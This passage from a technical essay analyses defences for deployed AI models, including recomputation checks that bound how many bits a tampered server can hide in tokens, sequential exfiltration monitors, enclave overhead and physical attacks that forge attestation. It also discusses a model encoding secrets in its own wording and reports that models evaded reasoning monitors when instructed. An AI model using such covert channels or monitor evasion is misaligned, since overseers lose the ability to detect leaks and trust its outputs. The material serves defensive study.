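Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, *g*ᵢ is the noise and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The seed fixes the noise, so a verifier with the same seed adds exactly the same amounts, and only rounding can make an honest server's choice differ from the verifier's. The verifier then measures the gap:

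*δ* = *z*(verifier's token) − *z*(server's token)

The gap is zero if the tokens match. If the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "bright" and 7.30 for "sunny", and the server sent "sunny", the gap is 0.01 and rounding is a good explanation. If "sunny" scored only 4.20, the gap would be 3.11, too large for rounding to be a good explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues decided how large a gap to tolerate by collecting gaps from servers they knew to be honest. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three candidates. The method works best if the verifier uses the same type of GPU and software as the server. When the researchers pooled honest results from different GPUs, they had to increase the tolerance. For one of their three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard score could then no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the correct 1.0, although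 other ways of combining the gaps restored much of the sensitivity.

Deciding which differences are harmless also takes some judgement, because an attacker can imitate any difference that a verifier tolerates. For the same Qwen model, one popular software package produced gaps about as large as those from storing part of the model's working memory at reduced precision. Karvonen and colleagues decided this was too much to accept as noise and left the package out of their main pool.

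Neither team tested the method with speculative decoding, which many services use to speed up their models. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that this could leave more room for hidden data.

### The limit on hidden information

Once the verifier has a tolerance, it can list the tokens it would accept at each position. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to choose from this list. If the list at position *t* has |*A*ₜ| tokens, the choice can carry at most log₂ |*A*ₜ| bits, and a whole answer can carry at most

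log₂ |*A*₁| + log₂ |*A*₂| + log₂ |*A*₃| + …

A list of one token can carry no information, a list of two can carry at most one bit, and a list of eight can carry at most three. These limits hold for any code, so the researchers don't have to guess which one an attacker would use.

Rinberg and colleagues built a likelihood score on this method, but in tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B it gave the worst possible rating to about 0.1% of tokens that the server had sampled correctly. They therefore also checked how highly the model had ranked the token before any noise was added. A token with a poor score counts as "suspicious" if the model ranked it near the top, and as "dangerous" if it did not. If the cut-off is the top eight, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits.

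They tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters on 500 real chat prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that an attacker could hide less than 0.5% of the maximum amount of information, a slowdown of at least 200 times. The maximum, which an attacker could reach by choosing freely from the whole vocabulary, is about 16 bits a token, so 0.5% of it is about 0.08 bits.

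Against a careful attacker, the slowdown would be smaller than it looks. An attacker who chose freely from the whole vocabulary would produce gibberish, which a perplexity filter would catch. If an attacker who has to write fluent text could hide one bit per token, a limit of 0.08 bits per token would slow the attack about twelve times. However, the limit is for the worst case, in which, for example, the recipient can reproduce the model's probabilities. A real attacker would probably achieve less.

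The false positive rate is unclear because it is given as below 10⁻² (1%) in the paper's abstract but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the main text. The rate applies to single tokens. If errors were independent, about 5% of harmless 500-token answers would contain at least one wrongly flagged token at a rate of 0.01%, and over 99% would at 1%.

Rinberg and colleagues prove tighter limits for a recipient who doesn't know the seed. They simplify their measurements by assuming that 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow only one. Under that assumption, a server without enough time to search through many possible answers can hide only slightly more than 0.02 bits a token. Another theorem covers a server that must commit to each token before it receives the randomness for the next. Its limit should be lower, but with the same values the printed formula gives about 0.86 bits, so it probably contains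 a mistake. The proof describes treating the forced tokens as coin flips, which would give about 0.0003 bits. The researchers call the 2% model very simplified and note that an attacker might find prompts with more near-ties.

### Large secrets and small ones

Whether these limits are low enough depends on the size of the secret. Suppose an attacker controls all the servers of a service that generates a million tokens a second, and wants to steal one terabyte of weights, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At one hidden bit per token, the theft would take about 93 days. At 0.005 bits per token, it would take about 51 years.

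| Hidden bits per token | Time to send one terabyte | Tokens to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 days | 256 |
| 0.08 (0.5% of 16 bits) | 3.2 years | 3,200 |
| 0.02 | 13 years | 12,800 |
| 0.005 | 51 years | 51,200 |

Rinberg and colleagues point out that if a leak takes months or years, the model may no longer be valuable by the time the leak is complete. A slow leak also gives the company's security staff more time to notice the intrusion. Even a limit of 0.08 bits could therefore be very useful for protecting weights.

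The same limits do little to protect a key. At 0.005 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit key takes 51,200 tokens, or 86 answers of 600 tokens each. The whole service generates that many tokens in about a twentieth of a second.

Random sampling has the same weakness. It works against a thief who has to tamper with millions of answers, because some will be in the sample, but a thief who wants only a 256-bit key could ignore the limit and send it in a single answer at one bit a token. If the verifier checks one answer in a hundred, that answer has a 99% chance of going unchecked. The service could instead hold back every answer until the verifier has passed it. With verification running at three to ten times the speed of generation, this might add very roughly a tenth to a third to the computation, and more if prompts are long. It would also delay the answers, and the thief could still send the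 key slowly within the tolerance.

A key can be as useful to an intruder as the weights themselves if the intruder can copy the encrypted weights from storage. Rinberg and colleagues make this point about encrypted backups, which a thief can copy and then open with only a small key. The best protection is probably to keep keys off the machine that chooses the tokens. That machine needs the weights, but a separate loader could use the decryption key and then erase it, and a separate server could handle users' session keys. Prompts are harder to protect because the model has to read them, and a page of a customer's text is only a few thousand bytes.

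### Combining evidence from many answers

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens and leave each service to decide when the scores justify an alarm. A patient attacker can keep every answer within the range of normal noise. A service that raises an alarm at the first suspicious token will eventually raise one on an honest server, however low the false positive rate is. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a rule for combining evidence that can run indefinitely while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote both earlier papers.

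Counting mismatches would not work, because between 41% and 87% of complete honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one. Honest mismatches differ from others in where they occur. The server's token differed in roughly 10% to 40% of cases when the verifier's two leading tokens were almost tied, but in fewer than 0.1% when the leading token was far ahead.

The monitor therefore asks of each answer whether it contains a mismatch where the leading token was ahead by more than a certain margin. It uses 125 honest answers to choose seven margins, and another 125 to estimate how often honest answers exceed each one. For each margin, it starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after every answer by

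1 + *λ* (*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and *q* is a cautious upper estimate of the honest rate. The monitor sets *λ*, the weight given to the new answer, using only earlier answers.

Suppose that *q* is 10% and *λ* is 5, the largest value the rule allows for that *q*. An answer with a wide-margin mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. On honest traffic, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If a tampered server produced such mismatches in four answers in a row, the score would rise from 1 to about 900.

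The monitor averages the seven scores and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. A 1939 theorem by Jean Ville guarantees that, on honest traffic, the average has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching that level, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that they underestimated the honest rates, which brings the total allowance for false alarms to 1%.

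The researchers tested the monitor against two simulated attackers on four open models. The seed-blind attacker can't see the random draws that the verifier will repeat, so some of its changes fall where honest mismatches are rare. The seed-aware attacker can see those draws and limits its changes to near-ties. For each setting, they drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers. The seed-aware results below are for the highest hiding rate they tried.

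| Model | Seed-blind: hidden bits per token | Seed-blind: median answers before alarm | Seed-aware: hidden bits per token | Seed-aware: streams detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor detected the attacker that did not know the seed in every attacked stream and raised no false alarms on honest ones. Keeping the seed away from the software that chooses tokens is therefore worth some engineering effort, though this is hard to guarantee on a fully compromised server.

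Against the seed-aware attacker, the result depended mainly on how noisy the model was. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Their honest token mismatch rates were three to four times those of the other two models, which made the attacker harder to detect. A tiny rounding difference might change which parts handle a token and so have a larger effect on the answer, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to establish this. At lower hiding rates, the attacker often escaped detection on the less noisy models too. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected every stream at 0.026 bits a token but only 5.6% at 0.010.

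The researchers conclude that such rates could considerably slow the theft of weights but would not prevent the theft of small secrets. By their figures, the undetected attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which ran over about 70,000 tokens at 0.030 bits each, could have carried about 2,100 bits, enough for eight 256-bit keys. Even quick detection might come too late to protect a key. If tampered answers were as long as honest ones, the seed-blind attacker would have sent between about 130 and 740 bits by the median alarm, and more than 256 on three of the four models.

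Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried the earlier token classifier, raising an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. It missed every seed-blind stream and raised false alarms on all the honest ones. The attacker always chose tokens that the model ranked highly, which the classifier labels only "suspicious", while honest sampling sometimes produced a low-ranked token that the verifier could not reproduce. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues never proposed this alarm rule. A token-level rule is also likely to raise false alarms on a long stream, since a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce about five false flags in the roughly 52,000 honest tokens of the Llama test.

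The 1% guarantee holds only if later traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set up the monitor. A new GPU type, a software update or a change in what users ask may require new measurements, and the operator has to be sure the server wasn't compromised when it collected the first ones. The researchers also ran requests one at a time. Commercial servers process many together, and changes in batch size are the most common source of numerical noise, so an attacker on a busy server might be harder to detect than in these tests. The simulated attackers also needed the service to return token probabilities along with the text, which some commercial services don't do. Withholding the probabilities would stop these particular attacks, but a slower code could work from the text alone.

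### Removing the numerical noise

The attacker can exploit only those differences between the server's results and the verifier's that the verifier can't explain. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that these differences can be explained. Rounding follows fixed rules, so a verifier that knows enough about how the server did the calculation should be able to repeat every rounding step. Cankaya reports doing so with software that imitates several types of NVIDIA GPU, so the verifier doesn't need the same hardware as the server. The server can also keep its normal settings instead of switching to slower ones that force identical results.

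If the verifier can reproduce an answer to the last bit, it accepts only one token at each position, so a tampered server could hide log₂ 1 = 0 bits per token in the wording of an answer that the verifier checks. Rounding errors would even help the auditor, since they are characteristic of the hardware and software that produced the answer.

The method works only if the server records the right information about each calculation, presumably including how it grouped requests together. Its software must also avoid atomic operations, in which many parts of the chip add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Imitating a GPU in software is normally much slower than using one, so an auditor would probably check only a small sample of answers. A thief could still send a key in an answer and hope that nobody checks it.

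### When the model writes the message itself

Recomputation, even if exact, shows only that the stated model produced the answer. Suppose a model has learned to write "sunny" in place of "bright" whenever the next bit of a secret is 1. It will give "sunny" nearly all the probability at that point. The verifier runs the same weights on the same prompt and gets the same probability, so the answer passes. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their scheme offers no defence if revealing the weights is the model's "intended behavior".

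Attestation does not detect the message either, because the approved model is running on approved software. The content filter receives text that reads as harmless advice about plants, so all three checks could work perfectly and still let the message out.

A model probably poses less risk to its own weights than to other secrets. A language model normally has no access to its weights as a list of numbers, so it could not copy them into an answer even if it had a code for doing so. But it can read the text it is working on, which may include a customer's documents, confidential instructions or a password pasted into the conversation. An agent with tools may also be able to read files. These secrets tend to be small, and capacity limits protect small secrets least. The recipient of a coded message would also have to know the code. Someone who tampered with the model's training could have planted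 one, and another copy of the same model might work one out, but both are inferences that none of these studies tested.

The closest measurements concern monitors that read a model's reasoning, the notes it writes before answering. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, could evade such monitors, mostly in adversarial tests that instructed them to do so. It added that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions, and that keeping reasoning open to monitoring remained a core research goal. Earlier OpenAI research had found that models' ability to control their written reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, although larger models had more control. If a model can evade a monitor when instructed to, it is safer to treat the monitor as an additional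 layer than as the main defence.

These results are only indirect evidence about hidden messages in answers. OpenAI says it has not seen Astra conceal reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. None of these studies measured how many bits a capable model could hide in its normal answers, how often a weaker monitor would notice, or whether a model would hide information this way without being told to.

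A researcher could partly measure this leakage by training a model to pass a known secret to a partner through its answers, then counting the bits that arrive under different monitors. Until then, the more dependable controls are those that apply equally to a dishonest model and a tampered server. A service can keep secrets out of the model's input or restrict answers to a fixed set of templates. It could also have a second, trusted model reword each answer, which would disrupt a code based on exact words but not one based on which facts the answer mentions or their order.

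## What laboratory tests show about enclave cost and security

Classifiers, recomputation and rewording take computing power, and running them in an enclave adds overhead. Researchers have measured this overhead on recent GPUs and found it small when the software is well tuned. The service also relies on the enclave to keep its keys secret and its attestation accurate, but other researchers have shown that someone who can open a server can defeat the main commercial enclaves with cheap equipment.

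### The cost in speed

For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published in June 2026, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid ran each workload twice on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, once in a confidential virtual machine with GPU confidential mode on and once in an ordinary virtual machine with it off. Both work for Confidential.ai, the vendor that published the SEV-SNP primer, so they presumably have an interest in reporting low overhead, but they also report some high figures.

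| Model | GPUs | Software and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Standard version of SGLang, a program for serving models | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | Patched SGLang, 256-token answers | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | Patched SGLang, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | Patched SGLang, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | Patched SGLang, 256-token answers | 14.4% |

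The GPU does its arithmetic at nearly full speed in confidential mode. Most of the delay on a single GPU comes from communication with the processor. Sending one command to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command has to pass through an encrypted channel. The extra time for each step of writing is therefore roughly

number of commands × 12.25 microseconds.

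In a test with another serving program, vLLM, each step needed about 185 commands, which gives a calculated delay of 2.27 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, as the step time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. This delay is the same however many users the GPU is serving, so a busy server loses a smaller share of its time.

In standard SGLang, the GPU normally starts on the next token while the processor is still copying out the last one. Confidential mode also makes the GPU wait for the copy to finish, and in the test with the most simultaneous requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%.

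Both problems have software fixes. A serving program can record a series of GPU commands in advance and submit them as one, which cut the slowdown in a synthetic test from 2.41 to 1.04 times. It can also move the copying to a separate worker so that the GPU doesn't wait. Asad and Grunseid found that the standard serving programs did not yet include this second change. Their before and after figures come from different models, and a fixed delay matters less for a model with 72 billion parameters than for one with 8 billion. However, they report elsewhere that the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the speed without confidential mode.

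Encrypting traffic between GPUs takes up about 10% to 18% of the bandwidth, and software can't remove this overhead. An operator can reduce the traffic by running a model on no more GPUs than it needs. On four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 lost half as much to encryption as on eight and still produced 94% as many tokens a second. Requests with short answers slow down the most because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, which takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

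NVIDIA's own benchmark used a single model, Qwen3.5-397B, on B300 GPUs with patched software. The company advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. Its 14 throughput results range from 1.0% to 7.5% below normal, averaging about 3.9% below, and only two reach 98%. NVIDIA lists time to first token among its measurements but leaves it out of the table.

The earlier *Confidential LLM Inference*, by Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich, reports that NVIDIA's H100 lost 4% to 8% of its throughput in confidential mode, and less with longer inputs and larger batches. The team also ran Llama 2 models entirely on Intel processors. On one processor, SGX reduced throughput by about 5% to 6% and TDX by about 6% to 11%. When they spread a model over two processors, TDX's overhead rose to between 12% and 24%, partly because the link between the processors encrypts all traffic. The baseline for these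 comparisons was a machine without virtualisation, and virtualisation alone reduced throughput by 2% to 5%. Asad and Grunseid compared one virtual machine with another, so their lower figures exclude that loss.

Neither Blackwell benchmark ran a classifier beside the main model, so they don't measure the combined overhead. In the nearest test, Chrapek and colleagues put a model and a searchable document database in enclaves and found an overhead of about 7%. The overhead of combining classifiers with confidential mode may exceed the 4% obtained by adding the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for its latest classifiers to the 3% for confidential mode. A classifier is small and does little arithmetic between commands, so the fixed delay per command might slow it proportionally more than it slows the main model. If each check needed 150 GPU commands and the model waited for the result, confidential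 mode would add 1.8 milliseconds per check. For a user who receives 50 tokens a second, checking after every token would add about 9% to the wait, and checking after every tenth token would add less than 1%.

Restarts also become slower. Asad and Grunseid measured data moving from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 normally. At those rates, 150 gigabytes of weights would take 43 seconds to load instead of 3. A service that has to restart to replace its filter could easily tolerate the delay. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the confidential virtual machine takes. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, and adds nothing to individual requests.

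### Three physical attacks

All of these benchmarks assume the enclave is secure. In September and October 2025, university researchers published three attacks on enclaves, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory and can observe or alter the data passing between them.

| Attack | Enclaves affected | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
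|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | The server's motherboard | Under €50 | Protected data, with a route to SGX attestation keys |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | The server's memory slots | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | The memory slots and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

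Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which KU Leuven describes as a weakness in the hardware architecture that nobody can easily fix. The same team reported a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but these do not stop Battering RAM. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Its interposer can be built from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

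The earlier attacks targeted DDR4, an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended WireTap to DDR5, which the latest servers use. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that were fully up to date and that Intel's own system rated as trusted. They reported that their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had cited about $170,000.

The attack also affects NVIDIA's confidential computing, because forging the processor's attestation makes the GPU's unreliable too, although the researchers do not report breaking the GPU itself. With a forged Intel report, they could present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. They then ran a language model's user interface that passed NVIDIA's attestation with no enclave protection.

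Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a news report emphasising that TEE.fail requires a compromised operating-system kernel as well as physical access. Compromising the kernel is a real obstacle for a technician acting alone, but not for a dishonest host, which already controls the operating system.

Part of the weakness comes from making enclaves larger. Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers encrypted up to 512 megabytes of memory, and its server enclaves encrypt up to a terabyte. To make this practical, the designers gave up some protection against altered or replayed data and chose encryption that always produces the same output for the same value at the same memory location. An observer can therefore recognise a repeated value without knowing the encryption key. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change this in existing processors.

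### What a stolen attestation key can do

An attacker who reads one enclave's memory learns that enclave's secrets. Stealing an attestation key is more serious, because it lets the attacker forge attestations for enclaves that don't exist.

A client can request an attestation report to confirm that a filter is running. The approved measurement is usually public because clients need it for comparison. Someone who holds the attestation key can copy that measurement into a false report, add the client's random number and their own public key, and sign it. The false report passes every check, so the client encrypts its prompt for a machine that may lack an enclave or a filter, or may run a different model.

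A thief with a stolen attestation key can forge a report showing that the filter is present, and the key service that guards the model's weights can accept the same report. The thief could then decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer and run the model without the filter. Revoking the attestation key afterwards would stop further forgeries but would not recover the weights.

An ordinary user who wants prohibited content from a cloud service can't carry out these attacks without help from someone near the hardware. The risk is greatest when the customer hosts the model, because the person who wants to remove the filter may also own the server. If the key service accepts any genuine processor of the right type, an attacker can buy one, extract its key at home and use it to forge a report about a different machine.

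The risk therefore grows with the number of processors that a service accepts. If each of *N* processors has an independent chance *p* of yielding its key to an attacker, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *p* were one in 100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, a service that accepts 10,000 processors would have a risk of about 9.5%, and one that accepts 50 would have a risk of 0.05%. Chuang and colleagues suggest this kind of restriction, in which a user accepts only specific processors in places known to be secure. They report that several blockchain projects have begun to do this or to check a server's location.

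Researchers extracted signing keys from ordinary cryptographic software running inside a confidential virtual machine, on a processor with AMD's newest protection against such attacks. A filter that signs a record of each decision would need such a key. Anyone who stole it could sign a record stating that the filter had approved an answer it never checked, without forging the attestation report.

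### The dispute over physical access

The chip makers say they never promised to stop attacks of this kind, and they do not deny the findings. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by stating that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no protection of integrity, against someone with physical access. It did not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel kept the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD likewise announced no mitigations in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), on the grounds that physical attacks fall outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a bulletin that credits Battering RAM's lead author, among others.

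The researchers reply that many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust whoever holds the hardware. Chuang and colleagues point to applications that rely on the operator for physical security while telling users they need not trust the operator. Researchers at KU Leuven argue that maintenance staff or a government could get the necessary access to a server in a data centre.

A threat model that excludes physical attacks is reasonable if the customer trusts the cloud provider's guards and wants protection from the provider's software and remote administrators. It is a poor basis for claiming that the provider cannot read the data, because the provider employs the guards. Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to understand how well the platform is physically protected. It also says that a stronger memory-protection mode, available on its two latest server generations,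 can provide additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it does not say the same about WireTap.

#### Proving where a server is

If safety depends on a server's location, attestation should cover that location. An employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves, compared the large cloud providers on this point in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. A normal report from a Google confidential virtual machine proves that the processor is genuine and identifies the firmware, but it has no signature from Google showing that the machine is in a Google data centre. Because Google publishes the firmware, someone could run it at home and produce a report that looks the same. Google also has a managed container service that does issue a signed token.

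Microsoft's Azure adds a signature from the operator, but its reports are complicated and the measurement mainly identifies Microsoft's own software. Amazon's Nitro gives a simple report that Amazon signs. Nitro doesn't encrypt memory the way the Intel and AMD enclaves do, so it doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

Intel has published a standard way for a company to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. A key service could then require both a valid attestation report and a statement from an operator it trusts. An attacker who extracted a key from a processor at home would have no such statement for that processor. Resetting a processor to its factory state changes its identifier and invalidates old statements, so the operator can recover after a theft. The tools for this had not yet shipped when the post appeared. The protection would also depend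 on the operator's physical security, so the customer would still be trusting the host, but knowingly.

#### Changes in 2026

AMD became somewhat more flexible about physical attacks in 2026. Its August bulletin, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. That processor signs attestation reports, so control of it might be as useful as a stolen key. AMD still places the attack outside its threat model, but it supplied firmware updates as an extra layer of defence. It had released the updates for its main server processors in November and December 2025. They do not address TEE.fail, for which AMD's 2025 bulletin planned no mitigation.

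### Attacks without opening the server

An attack that a host can carry out without physical access to the machine is a greater danger to cloud customers than one that requires opening it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP that lets a malicious host silently read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. The attack works through the motherboard's firmware, which AMD treats as untrusted in its threat model. AMD therefore can't dismiss Fabricked as out of scope, as it did the physical attacks. An output filter on such a machine would have the same problem as with a stolen key, because users could no longer rely on the attestation report that identifies the filter.

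A host may also learn something from an intact enclave by watching how it uses memory. The study TDXRay measured these patterns at a fine scale for Intel TDX. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD classed the techniques as already known and out of scope for its own products. It advised developers to write software whose running time and memory use don't depend on secret data. This is standard practice for encryption software but awkward for an output filter, which has to treat some texts differently from others. A filter that sends suspicious answers to a second classifier visibly does more work on them. The designer could hide the difference by running the second classifier on every answer, which would take more computation.

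### What the size and timing of answers reveal

Anyone who can watch the network connection can collect similar information without access to the server. Encryption hides the words of an answer but not the size of each message or when it was sent. When a service streams an answer one token at a time, the message sizes roughly follow the lengths of the words, and the pauses reflect how the model and its filter are working. Microsoft's Whisper Leak study, published in November 2025, showed that these patterns can reveal the topic of an encrypted, streamed conversation.

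An enclave alone doesn't prevent this eavesdropping, because messages have to leave the enclave. An output filter doesn't either, because a permissible answer about a medical condition may still reveal something the user wanted to keep private. The eavesdropper could be the host, an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network. Eavesdropping of this kind requires no access to the data centre, unlike the interposer attacks.

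The filter can make the leak worse. In a two-stage system, a slight pause partway through an answer may reveal that the first classifier flagged the exchange as suspicious. A stream that ends abruptly may reveal that the filter stopped it. An observer who could link these events to a user would learn that the filter had flagged that user, even though the provider's staff could not read the conversation.

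A service can hide much of this by sending messages of equal size at regular intervals and padding them when the model has produced too little text. For example, it could send a block every half second with room for 40 tokens. A model that writes 50 tokens a second would fill about 25 of those places on average. The padding would add little data, since text is small, and the user would see words arrive in small groups. If the filter already holds back the last 100 tokens, the extra wait of up to half a second is minor.

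The total length would still be visible. If answers can be from 1 to 1,024 tokens long, the length alone can carry up to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Padding every answer to the next power of two would leave only 11 possible lengths, which carry at most about 3.5 bits, but could nearly double the amount of text sent. To hide that an answer was blocked, the service would also have to pad the refusal notice and keep sending empty blocks for as long as a normal answer might take.

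The same measures also limit how much a tampered server can leak through timing. Rinberg and colleagues calculated limits on how much information an attacker could hide in the choice of words, assuming no side channel such as timing. A server that could choose between a short and a long pause after every token could send one extra bit per token, even if its wording passed both the filter and recomputation. Sending the output in regular blocks would prevent this, provided that a component outside the attacker's control, such as a separate filter enclave, sent them.

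### From the laboratory to a guarded data centre

A successful laboratory attack refutes a claim that an enclave makes reading its memory impossible, but it doesn't show how often such attacks happen in practice. The researchers chose the machine, had it to themselves and could start again when something went wrong. None of the studies estimates how many people could reach a given server in a commercial data centre, or how many of them would be willing and able to attack it.

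*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to get the equipment past all of these, install it in a live server and retrieve the results, probably with help from several people who might disclose the attack. The post argues that secret legal orders to a cloud provider are a quieter threat. It says the attack itself takes under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail, while the report that Schneier quotes calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack. The figures may cover different stages, but any of them would give a technician with a legitimate reason to open the server enough time.

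The lack of a known case of misuse would be only weak reassurance. KU Leuven says Battering RAM can be carried out without leaving a trace, and a client cannot tell a forged attestation report from a real one. Evidence would more likely come from a provider's access logs or a colleague of the attacker than from anything the enclave's users could check.

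## Private monitoring in commercial services

Logs help catch dishonest customers as well as dishonest hosts. An output filter checks one answer or one conversation, but some misuse can be detected only by comparing many requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives an example in the Axios article *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A user asks about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or about what security tools can detect. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

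To compare requests, a service has to keep the earlier conversation, which many business customers' contracts forbid. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep prompts or answers after processing them. An enclave would also stop the provider from reading them during processing. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a system meant to find patterns across requests without showing the text to staff.

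### What a history adds

Suppose, for illustration, that one customer in 100,000 is an attacker, and that attackers are three times as likely as other customers to send a certain kind of request. If each request were independent evidence, the odds that a customer who had sent *n* of them was an attacker would be about

3ⁿ / 100,000.

The chance is about 0.003% after one request, 0.24% after five, and 37% after ten. With a filter that keeps no record of earlier requests, it never rises above 0.003%.

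Real requests aren't independent, so long histories are less informative than the formula implies. A security consultant who asks one question about breaking into networks will probably ask nine more, which makes the ten together much weaker evidence than ten independent requests would be. A monitor that treated them as independent would raise false alarms about consultants with very high confidence.

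Some patterns of misuse can be detected without reading the text of requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A service could detect this by counting how many of an account's requests it had blocked, and that count reveals very little about the customer's business.

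Counting fails when no single request looks bad enough to block. Anthropic says this is true of state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which its classifiers can detect only by examining many requests together. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, describes a case from the company's September 2026 threat report in which attackers targeted roughly 50 organisations, divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A filter that checked only one agent's share of the work might not have flagged it.

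### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. The rule covers Mythos 5, Fable 5 (the same underlying model with added safeguards) and later models with similar capabilities. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Organisations with zero data retention had to turn retention on to use the new models.

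Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Credential theft was another reason for the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse came from people using business customers' stolen credentials. Such a person looks like a legitimate employee to the service. A change in behaviour may reveal them, but the provider can't detect the change without a record of normal behaviour.

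Customers had practical and legal objections. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. It may also restrict who can see certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and a reviewer at Anthropic would not be allowed to see them. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy frameworks and the EU's data protection regulation. That claim seems too broad, since the regulation allows storage that has a lawful basis, but a law firm may well have promised its clients stricter terms than the regulation requires.

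Stored conversations can also reach people whom neither the customer nor the provider chose. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that OpenAI was compelled to produce 20 million user chats in *The New York Times*' copyright lawsuit. Careful internal controls do not stop a court from ordering disclosure, but a provider cannot hand over conversations if it has no readable copy of them.

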